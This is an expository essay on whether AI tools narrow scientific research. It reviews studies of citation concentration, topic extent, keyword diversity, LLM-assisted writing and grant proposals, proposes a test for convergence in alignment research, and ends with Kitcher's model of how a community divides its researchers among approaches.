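Evans related concentration to how much of the literature was online, while Larivière and colleagues followed concentration over time and had no data on online access. If n papers are cited equally often, the Herfindahl index is 1/n, so the yearly growth in the number of papers published lowers it. If growth halved the index while online access raised it by 20%, the index would fall by 40% overall, and both studies would be right. Larivière and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out an effect of online access, but argue that an effect that doesn't show up in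 the totals must be marginal or an artefact.

Measured citation concentration also depends on whether uncited papers are included. Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière (2023), in *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations*, again found falling concentration, but attributed it mainly to a decline in uncited articles. A small example shows why uncited papers matter, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every paper has the same number of citations and close to 1 if a single paper has nearly all of them.

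| Measure | Five papers with 10 citations each, five with none | Five papers with 10 citations each, five with one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Herfindahl index | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Gini coefficient, all ten papers | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Gini coefficient, cited papers only | 0 | 0.41 |

Citations are more widely spread in the right-hand column, but the Gini coefficient of the cited papers rises because the calculation now includes five rarely cited papers.

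Citations are also an incomplete record of what people read. In a Cornell study described in The Wilson Quarterly, Philip Davis and colleagues found that people read free articles much more often than subscription articles but didn't cite them more.

### How much ground AI-assisted papers cover

Evans also co-wrote the best-known study of AI's effect on the breadth of science, which is the source of the 4.63% figure mentioned at the start. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, January 2026) examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology.

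To find papers that used AI, Hao and colleagues trained the language model BERT to classify titles and abstracts. The positive examples were papers from AI journals and conferences, and the negative examples were a random sample of other papers. Twelve experts then labelled 1,320 papers, with three judging each paper. The classifier had an F1 score of 0.875 out of 1 when compared with the experts' majority verdicts. This score combines the share of flagged papers that use AI with the share of AI papers that are flagged. The classifier flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total.

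Hao and colleagues then measured topic spread using embeddings of the titles and abstracts, from a model trained on scientific papers. For a sample of n papers with vectors p₁ to pₙ, they calculated the average

c = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

and defined the sample's knowledge extent as the distance from c to the paper farthest from it. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from the same field, calculated the extent of both samples, and repeated this 1,000 times. The equal sample sizes are important because a larger set is more likely to contain a distant paper. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for the AI papers. It was smaller in all six fields and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

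They also measured what they call follow-on engagement. If n papers cite the same earlier work, and there are k citations among those n papers, the engagement is

2k / (n(n − 1))

which is the fraction of possible citations that exist. Ten papers could cite one another in 45 pairs, so nine citations would give 20%. Engagement was 22% lower among papers that cited AI work. The abstract describes this as a drop in "scientists' engagement with one another", but the measure covers only citations between papers.

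Individual scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations and led their first project 1.37 years sooner. This looks like the pattern from the brainstorming experiments, but those experiments assigned access to AI at random, while the scientists in this study chose their own tools.

### Did AI cause the difference?

The study compares AI papers with other papers, so it can't show that science as a whole has narrowed. If 0.75% of papers cover a slightly narrower range of topics than the rest, all the papers together may still cover as wide a range as before. A field would narrow only if researchers gave up its outlying topics to do AI work, and neither measure tracks this.

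The extent of a sample also depends on a single paper, the one farthest from the average. But Hao and colleagues found that the AI papers were also more concentrated when measured by entropy, which reflects how all the papers in a sample are distributed, so this is less of a problem than it seems.

A reader who works at Google DeepMind raised a more serious objection in a comment on Programmable Mutter, the political scientist Henry Farrell's newsletter. The reader pointed out that the classifier selects papers with shared vocabulary, such as "neural network", and that this vocabulary brings the papers closer together in the embedding space. AI may also be useful only in certain areas, which would make AI papers less varied even if nobody had changed topic.

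Researchers could test this by using titles and abstracts to select papers that share some other method, such as gene editing or X-ray crystallography, and calculating their extent in the same way. If their extent was also about 5% smaller than that of other papers in their field, the 4.63% figure would be weak evidence of an effect specific to AI. The article doesn't report such a comparison, so the figure is hard to interpret.

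An independent study supports the finding that AI papers are concentrated. Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, used a different language model to identify the methods in 227 million works, including works in the social sciences and humanities. Works that used AI methods focused on fewer topics than works that used other methods. This result doesn't show whether AI drew researchers to those topics or was better suited to them.

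Castro-Torres and colleagues also found that papers often don't mention their use of AI in the abstract. They detected AI methods in 2.1% of *PLOS ONE* papers from the abstract alone and in 7.6% from the full text, though they didn't check how many of the full-text detections were false. The non-AI papers in Hao and colleagues' comparison therefore probably include many that used AI without saying so in the abstract.

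The career advantages are even harder to attribute to AI. In their career analysis, Hao and colleagues count anyone who has published an AI-augmented paper as an AI scientist, so prolific authors are more likely to qualify by chance. If every paper had a 0.75% chance of using AI, someone with three papers would have about a 2% chance of qualifying, and someone with 30 papers about a 20% chance. If the same rule applies to the productivity comparison, AI users would seem more productive even if AI had no effect. They found that the advantage persisted among scientists with similar early careers, which makes a real benefit more plausible, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish causation.

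Hao and colleagues think engagement dropped because AI papers attract "lonely crowds", in which many researchers work on a popular topic without building on one another's results. But they found that the papers citing an AI paper cover 3.46% more ground than those citing a non-AI paper. The Google DeepMind reader takes this as a sign that AI research produces tools for many kinds of work. That would also explain the lower engagement, since a cardiologist and a geologist who use the same image classifier have no reason to cite each other.

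To support their reading, Hao and colleagues compared pairs of papers that cite the same earlier work. The closest pairs that didn't cite each other were 76.5% closer in the embedding space than the closest pairs that did, which suggests that some researchers were unknowingly duplicating work. However, the sample contained about ten times as many pairs that didn't cite each other, so some of them would probably have been closer by chance.

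Other evidence suggests that AI benefits individual papers. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that research using AI tended to be more novel, both in its objects of study and in how it combined existing knowledge. Science as a whole could still have narrowed, since novel papers can resemble one another.

### The pull towards data-rich problems

Most of the tools in Hao and colleagues' study can't suggest a research idea. The most common included support vector machines, which sort cases into categories; principal component analysis, which condenses many variables into a few; and convolutional neural networks, which recognize patterns in images. Large language models were also among the most common, but most of the data comes from the decades before they were widely available.

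Another reader of Farrell's newsletter objected that principal component analysis is a decades-old statistical technique, and that if it counts as AI, linear regression might too. In that case the study may be describing long-term changes in quantitative science. In a reply to the Google DeepMind reader, Farrell agreed that the study isn't about current uses of language models. He reads it as a claim about how scientists now deploy AI, and thinks the underlying problem is existing incentives, which language models could make worse.

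Hao and colleagues attribute the narrowing to these tools' need for a lot of data. They found that how much a topic's researchers adopted AI was related to the availability of data, but hardly at all to the topic's popularity, earlier impact or funding priority. Suppose a field has two open problems, one with a public archive of a million images and the other with 30 specimens. A researcher with an image classifier can use it only on the first problem. The resulting papers come quickly and attract citations, so other researchers follow, and fewer people work on the specimens. Hao and colleagues worry most about questions about the origins of natural phenomena, where data is necessarily scarce.

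This route to convergence differs from shared brainstorming because nobody has to ask a model for an idea. Two labs could write their own software, never use a chatbot and still end up working on the same dataset. Shared brainstorming could also affect fields that need no data, such as philosophy.

The remedies also differ. A new instrument or survey might make a data-poor problem easier to study, but asking several models for ideas or telling them more about the researcher wouldn't. The University of Chicago suggests rewarding research in areas with little data, and its page *The Thrill of Surprise* calls for AI systems that extend what scientists can observe and test in experiments. Researchers could check the data explanation by tracking AI papers after a large dataset is released. If the explanation is right, those papers should move towards the new data whether or not the scientists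 writing them use the same chatbot.

The two routes could reinforce each other, since a language model has probably been trained on more text about problems with plenty of data. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) applied a detector of AI use to the titles and abstracts of 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. Language model use was associated with a shift in the average topic, more strongly in medicine, and the paper suggests a move towards data-rich topics as a plausible reason. In medicine, the range of topics expanded at first but later contracted. The early expansion is consistent with Kusumegi and colleagues' finding that early adopters cited slightly less prominent work. As in that study, though, signs of AI writing don't show whether a model influenced the choice of topic.

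Even if data draws researchers together, the result may not be harmful. Marginal Revolution's *Claims about AI and science* (2026) makes this point about the 4.63% figure and describes the study's numbers as specific to their context. Hao and colleagues also accept that overlapping work can help with replication and lead to solid solutions sooner, but they worry that researchers will keep improving the explanations they already have and miss better ones elsewhere.

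### Computer science since 2017

Hao and colleagues left out computer science and mathematics because researchers in those fields develop AI methods. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026), which Evans also co-authored, covers 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. For each year, Lu, Bao and colleagues took the ten most distinctive keywords from every abstract, counted how many papers had each keyword, and calculated the Gini coefficient of the counts.

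The coefficient stayed around 0.26 until 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. It then rose to 0.33 within eight years. Over the same period, AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40% to more than 55%. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so its suggestions can't have started this trend. More likely, researchers saw how well the new approach worked and moved towards it.

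However, the coefficient can rise just because the literature grows. The calculation includes only keywords that appear at least once, and a larger literature contains more rare keywords, which can raise the coefficient as rare items did in the earlier example of cited papers. Lu and colleagues repeated the calculation with five and 15 keywords per paper, but they don't report repeating it with the same number of papers from each year. Growth alone is still an unlikely explanation, because the coefficient hardly changed before 2017, when the field was also growing.

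Growth could also narrow a field more substantively. Lu and colleagues cite Johan Chu and Evans's *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021) as evidence that attention in growing fields concentrates on an increasingly entrenched canon. A plausible reason is that researchers who can't keep up with thousands of new papers fall back on the ones everybody knows. This needn't contradict the finding that citations are spreading out, since more papers can receive a few citations while the same classics remain the most cited. A large field could therefore settle on established work even without AI.

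Lu and colleagues also tracked researchers who moved between AI, systems (such as networks and databases) and theory. Of 918,862 moves, 53.8% were into AI. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because if as many people left AI as joined it, moves into AI could make up as much as 50% of the total. AI did gain researchers every year, but many also left. (Lu and colleagues describe the typical newcomer as mid-career, although by their own definition of academic age the probability of moving peaks almost 32 years after a person's first paper.)

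Their main argument is about what happens after a breakthrough. They treat each noun as an idea. An idea counts as established once it appears in at least ten papers in two consecutive years, and as dead after three years without meeting that standard. The share of new ideas jumped after AlexNet, an image recognition system from 2012, and again after the Transformer, then declined both times. The number of active ideas also rose to a higher peak after each breakthrough and then fell, modestly after AlexNet and steeply after the Transformer.

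Lu and colleagues think that each breakthrough combines ideas that the previous approach left unused, so if everyone moves to the winning approach, the field loses the variety of ideas it needs for the next breakthrough. They found a similar rise and fall in structural biology after advances in cryo-electron microscopy and after AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures. Corporate funding doesn't seem to be necessary for the pattern, because the microscopy advances came out of academic laboratories.

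The evidence for the rise and fall is better than the evidence for the explanation. A noun can disappear because researchers tested the idea and rejected it, or because they started using another word. Some of the recent decline may also be an artefact of incomplete data. A noun counts as established in 2024 only if at least ten papers also contain it in 2025, and the data comes from December 2025, before the database could have indexed all of that year's papers. Lu and colleagues say that the period since 2022 is too short for a firm conclusion.

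Lu and colleagues also used a simulation to test whether peer review could make crowding worse. Several large AI conferences now require authors who submit more papers to do more reviewing. In the simulation, five of the 100 scientists submitted about ten times as many papers as the others, and reviewers preferred work close to their own. The more closely reviewing was tied to submissions, the more the accepted papers clustered around the interests of those five. The simulation gave reviewers' tastes much more weight than a paper's quality, and Lu and colleagues present the result only as proof that such a policy could narrow a field.

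## How to detect AI-driven convergence in a field's publications

To show that AI has narrowed a field, a study has to show that the field's publications have become more alike and that AI models caused the change. A study can do the first without the second. Hao and colleagues' 4.63% figure, for example, may accurately measure how much less ground AI papers cover, but it doesn't explain why.

### Measures that can disagree

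Studies usually measure convergence by the average distance between pairs of papers, the entropy of their topics, or each paper's similarity to its nearest neighbour. Many report nearest-neighbour similarity as the share of papers with a near-duplicate.

Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers, 50 on each of 20 topics. Two papers have a similarity of 0.2 if they are on the same topic and 0 if they are not. If 100 of the papers then become 50 near-identical pairs, each within a topic, the similarity of those pairs rises from 0.2 to about 1. But the field has 499,500 pairs, so average similarity rises by only 50 × 0.8 / 499,500, or about 0.00008. The share of papers with a near-duplicate rises from 0 to 10%.

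Other changes affect the measures differently. In this table, the effective number of topics is e raised to the power of the entropy.

| Change in the field | Average similarity | Effective number of topics | Papers with a near-duplicate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 papers form 50 near-identical pairs | +0.00008 | 20 (no change) | 0% to 10% |
| One topic grows to 240 papers and the other 19 shrink to 40 each | +0.008 | 20 to 16 | 0% (no change) |
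| Every paper adds the same standard text, which raises every similarity by 0.01 | +0.01 | 20 (no change) | 0% (no change) |

Average similarity would barely rise if pairs of strangers took the same idea from a chatbot. It rises 125 times as much when everyone adds the same standard text. Nearest-neighbour measures have a different weakness, since they rise with the number of documents compared, as in Xu and colleagues' test.

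### Passages that resemble recent work

In *More of the same?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) applied the nearest-neighbour approach to passages. They ran eight searches, on subjects from astrophysics to psychology, in CORE, a database of open-access research, and collected about 26,000 papers from 2015 to 2025. For each subject and year, they compared 300 papers with 3,000 papers from the previous five years. The comparison pool stayed the same size, so later papers didn't have more potential matches.

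They divided the papers into passages of about 160 words. Two passages matched if their embedding similarity was at least 0.84 and they shared at least six distinctive terms, but no author and no five-word sequence. These rules pick out passages that are closely related in content but not copied word for word.

The average share of a paper's text that matched recent work roughly tripled, from 0.432% between 2015 and 2020 to 1.343% in 2025. The increase came mainly from more papers having a match. In 2025, 25.2% of papers had at least one, and dividing 1.343% by 25.2% shows that about 5% of the text in those papers matched. Doron-Arad and Mossel found a citation in only 5.3% of the matched pairs of papers. They repeated the analysis for three subjects in a second database, Europe PMC, where the share of matching text rose from 1.556% to 2.972%.

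ChatGPT can't have started this rise. Doron-Arad and Mossel tested each year from 2018 to 2023 as the start of a steady increase, and 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release, fit best. A flat line followed by a straight upward one matches the data closely, with a correlation of 0.99. On that line, about 40% of the increase would have happened by 2022. AI models may have contributed to the rest. Doron-Arad and Mossel think the models probably sped up an existing trend, but say their study can't establish the cause.

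They also tested whether the matching passages shared ideas. One language model summarized each passage's central idea, and another compared the summaries without seeing the passages. It found 139 pairs with the same idea in 2025, compared with about 26 a year between 2015 and 2020. However, the test included only passages that already matched, so chatbot editing could raise the count without making the ideas more alike. For example, two passages about the same idea might once have had a similarity of 0.82, just below the threshold. If a chatbot edited both into the same style, their similarity could rise to 0.85, and the pair would be counted.

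### Steady topics in most disciplines

Average distances show much less change. For *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 2.5 million full-text papers from 2015 to 2025. The papers in computer science, mathematics and physics came from arXiv, and those in the health and life sciences came from PubMed Central (PMC), an archive of biomedical research. They described each paper by how often it used terms from a vocabulary based on Wikipedia's page and section titles. If P and Q are the term frequencies of two papers and M is the average of P and Q, the Jensen-Shannon distance between the papers is

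√(½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M))

where Σ means adding up over all terms. The distance is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the papers have no terms in common. Most pairs of papers share very little, so the averages are close to 1.

Bekkerman and colleagues averaged this distance over 100,000 random pairs per discipline and year, then fitted a line to each discipline's annual averages and let its slope change in 2022. Physics and mathematics were practically flat throughout. In computer science the average fell by 0.016 over the decade, but the decline began long before ChatGPT and slowed after 2022. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the decline to the discipline's move towards deep learning and generative AI, which fits Lu and colleagues' finding that keywords became more concentrated after 2017.

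The health and life sciences at first seemed to converge rapidly after 2022. Much of this apparent convergence came from standard text about licences, ethics approval and authors' contributions, which more and more biomedical papers include. When Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 such terms, both disciplines came much closer to a steady trend. In the health sciences, the remaining data still favoured a faster decline by about seven to one, but this evidence disappeared when they left out 2025. They suspect the cause was boilerplate that their filter missed. The filter could also have hidden some real convergence in methods, because the 105 terms include "statistical analysis", "study design" and "experimental design".

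These results are compatible with the rise in matching passages. If a discipline publishes 30,000 papers a year and 10% of them form near-identical pairs, only one in 300,000 of all possible pairs is near-identical, and a random sample of 100,000 pairs would probably contain none. A growing share of a discipline's papers can therefore contain a passage that resembles recent work while its topics remain as varied as before.

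### Estimating model use from word frequencies

Neither study identifies which papers a model helped to write. Researchers usually estimate this from marker words, which models use more than people do. Suppose a share β of all papers had a model's help. A marker word appears in a share h of the papers written without help and a share m of those written with it. The share of all papers that contain the word is then

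q = (1 − β)h + βm

which gives β = (q − h) / (m − h). Researchers can estimate h by extending the trend from before ChatGPT. They can't observe m, but it can't be more than 1, so β must be at least (q − h) / (1 − h).

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, give the example of the word "these", which appeared in 50% of PMC abstracts in December 2025, while the earlier trend predicted 33%. The trend therefore predicted that 67% of abstracts would lack the word, and dividing the 17-point excess by that 67% shows that at least 25% of abstracts had a model's help. This is a loose bound because many assisted abstracts don't contain "these". Counting papers that contain at least one word from a long list gives a tighter bound, since almost every assisted paper contains one. With this method, Holzwarth and colleagues estimated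 that 89% of PMC papers from December 2025 had a model's help somewhere in the main text.

Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that models were used in 31% of PMC abstracts and 52% of full papers from 2024. Earlier estimates were much lower. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) compared several of them and concluded that about 10% of papers published in 2024 showed signs of model use. Holzwarth and colleagues point out that some earlier studies reported only the gap q − h, which is always smaller than the true share.

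Other researchers have a model rewrite old texts and estimate m from the rewrites, so the result depends on the model and the prompt. According to Holzwarth and colleagues, two studies that did this with computer science abstracts from early 2024 estimated 18% and 35%.

The choice of which words to count matters too. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) counts only style words, because the use of words like "neural" and "climate" depends on what people are studying. Marker words go out of date. Bekkerman and colleagues found that the use of "delve" peaked in 2024 and fell sharply the next year.

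Marker words, like the detector in Kusumegi and colleagues' study, are a poor guide to where an idea came from. Kousha and Thelwall (2025), in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, tracked 12 marker words across six databases and warn that these words can't distinguish text a model wrote from text it edited or text by people who have picked up the style. Model use also varies greatly with language. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated it in 2025 at 85% for papers from South Korea and 28% for papers from the UK, so comparing papers with and without markers is partly a comparison of countries. If nine in ten papers had a model's help, there would also be few unassisted papers to compare against.

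### AI-assisted grant proposals

Researchers write grant proposals before they do the work, so proposals reflect their choice of direction sooner than papers do. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 5,700 confidential proposals that two large American universities submitted between 2021 and 2025, 4,100 to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1,600 to the National Science Foundation (NSF). It also analysed the public abstracts of 131,000 awards from the two agencies.

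In one study of grant proposals, researchers used word frequencies to estimate how much of each abstract an AI model had modified. They measured distinctiveness as the average embedding distance between an abstract and everything the same agency had funded the year before, then ranked the abstracts within each agency and year from 0 to 100. They controlled for year, field, funding amount and investigator. Controlling for investigator is the most useful because it compares each researcher's heavily assisted proposals with the same researcher's other proposals.

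At both agencies, proposals and awards with more AI use tended to be less distinctive. The table compares grants at the 75th percentile of AI use with those at the 25th.

| Outcome | NIH | NSF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distinctiveness rank of awards | About 4 points lower | About 5 points lower |
| Chance of funding | About 4 percentage points higher | No detectable difference |
| Early publications from the award | About 5% more | No detectable difference |
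| Early publications among the 5% most cited | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |

According to Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* (2026), the differences between the agencies persisted when the team looked only at biomedical research. In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants*, Qian said they could only speculate about the reason, but suggested that reviewers may reward incremental projects that promise several papers.

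The difference between the agencies is clearer in publications than in funding decisions, where there may be no difference. On a scale where AI use goes from none to all of an abstract, the estimated effect on the chance of funding was 0.19 at NIH and 0.02 at NSF. But the 95% confidence interval for NSF runs from about −0.16 to 0.21, which includes the NIH estimate.

Qian and colleagues also tested whether AI had changed only the wording. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from 2021, and the average distinctiveness hardly changed. This is evidence that the ideas in assisted proposals are more conventional, but the test used grants from before ChatGPT. The distinctiveness of a 2025 proposal is measured against 2024 awards, many of which were also edited with AI, so a shared style could now make the proposal score as less distinctive.

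Studies differ on how much rewriting changes a text's embedding. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that rewritten texts stay close in meaning to the originals. But *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) measured shifts in embeddings even when the prompt asked for minimal edits, and *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing* (2025) used embeddings to distinguish original abstracts from GPT-revised versions. Both findings can be true. If rewriting moves each text's embedding only a little but always in the same direction, more pairs of texts will cross a similarity threshold.

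Comparing proposals by the same researcher doesn't control for every difference between them. Someone might use a chatbot for a routine proposal due the next day and write their most ambitious one alone. Qian and colleagues describe their results as correlations, not causal estimates.

Their measure also can't show whether an agency's grants have become less varied overall. Ranks within a year always average about 50, so if every proposal moved closer to past awards by the same amount, the ranks would stay the same. This is one reason the finding is compatible with flat topic diversity in physics and mathematics. The most plausible reading of the three studies is that AI-assisted work tends to be more conventional and more papers now contain familiar passages, but neither change has been large enough to measurably narrow whole disciplines.

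### Editing and self-selection

Editing alone can produce a trend that looks like convergence. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) used ChatGPT to polish 1,000 abstracts that Chinese authors had written in 2020. The research stayed the same, but the vocabulary became more sophisticated and the sentence structure simpler, as in the published literature after ChatGPT's release. *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025) found that between 2022 and 2024, AI-assisted papers from outside the United States moved 0.4% closer to American scientific English than comparable papers without AI. The study compared papers from the same journal and year, so a change of topic is an unlikely explanation.

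Self-selection is harder to address, because people who adopt models may already have been changing how they work. One approach is to compare groups whose membership doesn't depend on AI use. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) did this with 13,847 articles, grouped by whether English is the dominant language in the country of the first author's institution. After 2022, abstracts from countries where English isn't dominant became less novel relative to those from countries where it is. But authors in the first group also have more reason to use models for editing, so the design reduces self-selection but doesn't rule out that wording explains the difference. The paper doesn't treat the result as a causal estimate.

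### A test for alignment research

Attributing convergence to AI brainstorming is especially hard in AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. ChatGPT gave alignment researchers both a tool for finding ideas and a new subject to study, and the new subject alone could have narrowed the field.

No published study seems to have separated these effects for alignment, but researchers could build a test from the methods above. Besides papers, its corpus should include posts from the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, where alignment researchers often publish early ideas. Existing collections of alignment texts would provide a start. A preprint and the forum post announcing it would look like near-duplicates, so the test should merge versions of the same work and ignore matches between documents with a shared author. It should also analyse papers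 and posts separately, because a shift from one to the other could otherwise look like a change in diversity.

The test would draw the same number of documents from each half-year, perhaps 100 papers and 100 posts, and compare them with a fixed number from the preceding two years. To reduce the influence of style, the same model would first condense every document into a short description of its problem and approach. The model might make the descriptions more alike, but it should do so about equally in every period.

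At least two alignment researchers would then label the problem and approach in each description without seeing the author, venue or date. They would use the labels to calculate the effective number of approaches. The categories would need to come from documents across the whole period. If they came only from 2018 documents, most later approaches would be labeled "other", and the field would seem to have converged.

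The next step is to extend the trend from before ChatGPT and see how far the later results depart from it. Subtracting the same departure in a comparison field removes changes that affected both:

(alignment observed − alignment expected) − (comparison observed − comparison expected)

At least two comparison fields would be useful. Machine translation research has also shifted toward language models, so it would help account for the change in subject matter. Ecologists can use the same chatbots but mostly don't study them, so ecology would help account for changes in publishing. Researchers in both fields use AI, though, and if models narrowed all three fields equally, subtracting the trends in the comparison fields would remove the effect the test is meant to detect.

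A more direct sign would be research moving closer to what models suggest. For each year, several models would read a sample of the earlier alignment literature and propose ideas. The test would then measure how close the next year's research came to them, much as *HindSight* matches generated ideas to later papers. Closeness alone wouldn't show influence, because models often suggest obvious next steps that researchers would have taken anyway. The earlier papers' own suggestions for future work provide a baseline:

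excess closeness = similarity to the nearest model idea − similarity to the nearest human suggestion

with equal numbers of model ideas and human suggestions. If researchers have been taking ideas from models, this figure should rise after 2022.

A recent model's training data probably includes the papers its ideas are being compared with, which could distort the measurement. Using a model whose training data ended in late 2022 avoids this problem for later papers. But its training data would still include many earlier papers, which would make its ideas look too similar to research from before ChatGPT and hide part of any later rise in similarity. A measured rise would therefore be fairly convincing evidence of convergence, but finding no rise would be only weak evidence against it.

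The main explanations predict different combinations of results.

| Explanation | Near-duplicates among the condensed descriptions | Effective number of approaches | Excess closeness to model ideas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers take ideas from models | Rise | Probably falls | Rises |
| Models edit the writing | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Standard formats spread | Little change | Little change | Little change |
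| Interest shifts to language models | May rise | Falls, as in machine translation | Little change |

Asking a sample of authors where their ideas came from would be another check. They won't always remember, but their answers would be more informative than a count of marker words.

### How small a change the test could detect

A small field may not produce enough documents to reveal convergence. Suppose the share of alignment documents with a near-duplicate doubles from 4% to 8%. With 200 documents from before ChatGPT and 200 from after, a standard test would detect the change only about 40% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would require about 550 documents from each period, or about 1,860 from each if the share rose only to 6%. The true requirements are higher because near-duplicates come in pairs, so the documents aren't independent.

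Collecting more documents doesn't make up for having few years of data. Bekkerman and colleagues had only three annual averages after 2022. In a version of their analysis that resampled 5.5 million individual pairs, the change in 2022 became statistically significant in every discipline, but so did an imaginary change in 2019. With that much data, any slight bend in a trend looks significant. Half-yearly samples would give the alignment test more data points, but each would be noisier and neighbouring points would tend to resemble each other.

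A result that isn't statistically significant could still hide a sizeable effect. In the life sciences, Bekkerman and colleagues found no significant change in slope, but they couldn't rule out an additional decline of 0.0044 by 2025, more than a quarter of the decline in computer science over the whole decade. A study of alignment should state in advance how much narrowing would matter, then report whether the data rule out that much.

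The researchers could also check the test on old data first, by replacing 5% of the descriptions from 2019 with ideas from a model. They could repeat this with different random selections and count how often the test detects the planted ideas. If it usually misses them, running it on the later documents would be of little use.

Even a clear result from one field could be due to a major funder's new priorities or a large lab's change of agenda rather than a shared chatbot. Running the test on ten small fields would help, since a single funder or lab is unlikely to have influenced all of them at once.

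## How a community should divide its researchers among approaches

Whether a field is worse off for working on fewer approaches depends on how much each approach gains from extra people. Kitcher (1990) argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* that a community can do better by keeping some members on an approach that everyone in it considers weaker.

He imagined that one morning in 1787 the evidence favoured the phlogiston theory of combustion over Lavoisier's new chemistry by 0.51 to 0.49, and that an experiment at noon reversed the numbers. If every chemist worked on the better-supported theory, they would all work on phlogiston before noon and all switch to Lavoisier's theory soon afterwards. Someone in charge of the community would want some chemists working on each theory throughout.

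Kitcher compares two ways of distributing researchers. In the individually rational distribution, each person picks the approach that looks best on its merits. The community optimum is the distribution that gives the field the best chance of reaching its goal. To find the optimum he uses a return function, p(n), which is the probability that an approach produces an answer if n people work on it. It is zero when n is zero, rises as people join and levels off at a ceiling that depends on the approach. A simple version is

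p(n) = c × (1 − e^(−kn))

where c is the ceiling and k measures how quickly the approach responds to extra people. If two approaches share the same k and never both succeed, the best number of people on the better one is

N/2 + (ln c₁ − ln c₂) / 2k

for a field of N researchers. In other words, the better approach gets half the field plus a fixed number of people. If that comes to more than N, everyone should work on it.

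### Fifty researchers and two approaches

Suppose a field has 50 researchers and two approaches to a problem. The first is viable with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.3, independently of each other. Each researcher on a viable approach independently has a 0.1 chance of success. With n researchers, the first approach succeeds with probability 0.6 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ), which has the same form as the return function above.

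| Researchers on the first and second approach | First succeeds | Second succeeds | At least one succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 and 0 | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| 36 and 14 | 59% | 23% | 68% |
| 30 and 20 | 57% | 26% | 69% |
| 25 and 25 | 56% | 28% | 68% |

Moving 20 people off the first approach costs it only about two percentage points, because 30 people are already very likely to succeed if it is viable at all. The same 20 people give the second approach a 26% chance. The best split is 31 to 19, but anything near it is almost as good. (The formula gives 28 to 22 because it assumes that the approaches never both succeed.)

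Each researcher has a 6% chance of success on the first approach and a 3% chance on the second, however many others work on either, so none of the 50 has a personal reason to switch to the second. If they all choose the approach with the better odds, the field ends up in the top row.

### When everyone should work on the same approach

Some approaches need a minimum number of people, such as a team large enough to build a detector. If both approaches in the example need at least 25, the field can still split evenly and have a 68% chance of success. If they need 26, it can staff only one properly, and it does best by putting everyone on the first, for a 60% chance. Kitcher found the same pattern with return functions that start slowly, rise steeply and then level off. The field should split if half its members are more than enough to bring either approach to its ceiling, and concentrate on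 the better approach if reaching the ceiling takes everyone.

Small fields should concentrate too. With the same probabilities, a field of 12 or fewer researchers does best with all of them on the first approach, because each additional researcher adds more there than on the second.

Splitting also helps less if the approaches tend to fail together. Suppose the second approach can be viable only if the first is, perhaps because both depend on the same assumption. The 30 to 20 split then gives about 59%, slightly worse than putting everyone on the first. A field could therefore have many approaches but little protection against being wrong. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* calls the assumption that research strategies are perfectly correlated unsatisfactory and "the other extreme". Real approaches presumably fall somewhere in between.

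Urgency can favour concentration as well. For a choice between two theories, Kitcher derives a rough condition for splitting the field:

p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

Here q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that each theory is true, and p is the chance that the true one overcomes its current problems. u₁ is the value of everyone having worked on the true theory, and u₂, which is smaller, is the value of a split field settling the question. For the chemists at 0.51 and 0.49, the right-hand side is only 0.02 × u₁, so splitting is nearly always better. At 0.8 and 0.2 it is 0.6 × u₁, and splitting can't be better unless u₂ is more than 60% of u₁. If people need to act on the answer soon, u₂ is lower because they have to wait for a split field to settle the question.

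A community doesn't necessarily do best when each researcher avoids what others are doing. Some models treat research as a search across an unknown landscape in which some approaches yield more than others. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) argue in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor* that deliberately seeking novel approaches need not be the best strategy in such a search.

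### How competition for credit spreads researchers out

Ambition can partly replace a central planner in dividing researchers among approaches. In Kitcher's model, researchers who only want a prize serve their field better than researchers who only want to follow the best method. A prize-seeker's chance of winning with an approach is p(n)/n, where n is the number of people on the approach and p(n) is the chance that it succeeds, so crowding makes an approach less attractive.

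In the example, suppose the first person to succeed with each approach wins a prize. If all 50 researchers choose the first approach, each has about a 1.2% chance of winning, but one who moved to the second would have a 3% chance. Researchers keep moving until the split is 36 to 14, when nobody gains by switching. The field's chance of success is then 68%, less than one percentage point below the best possible.

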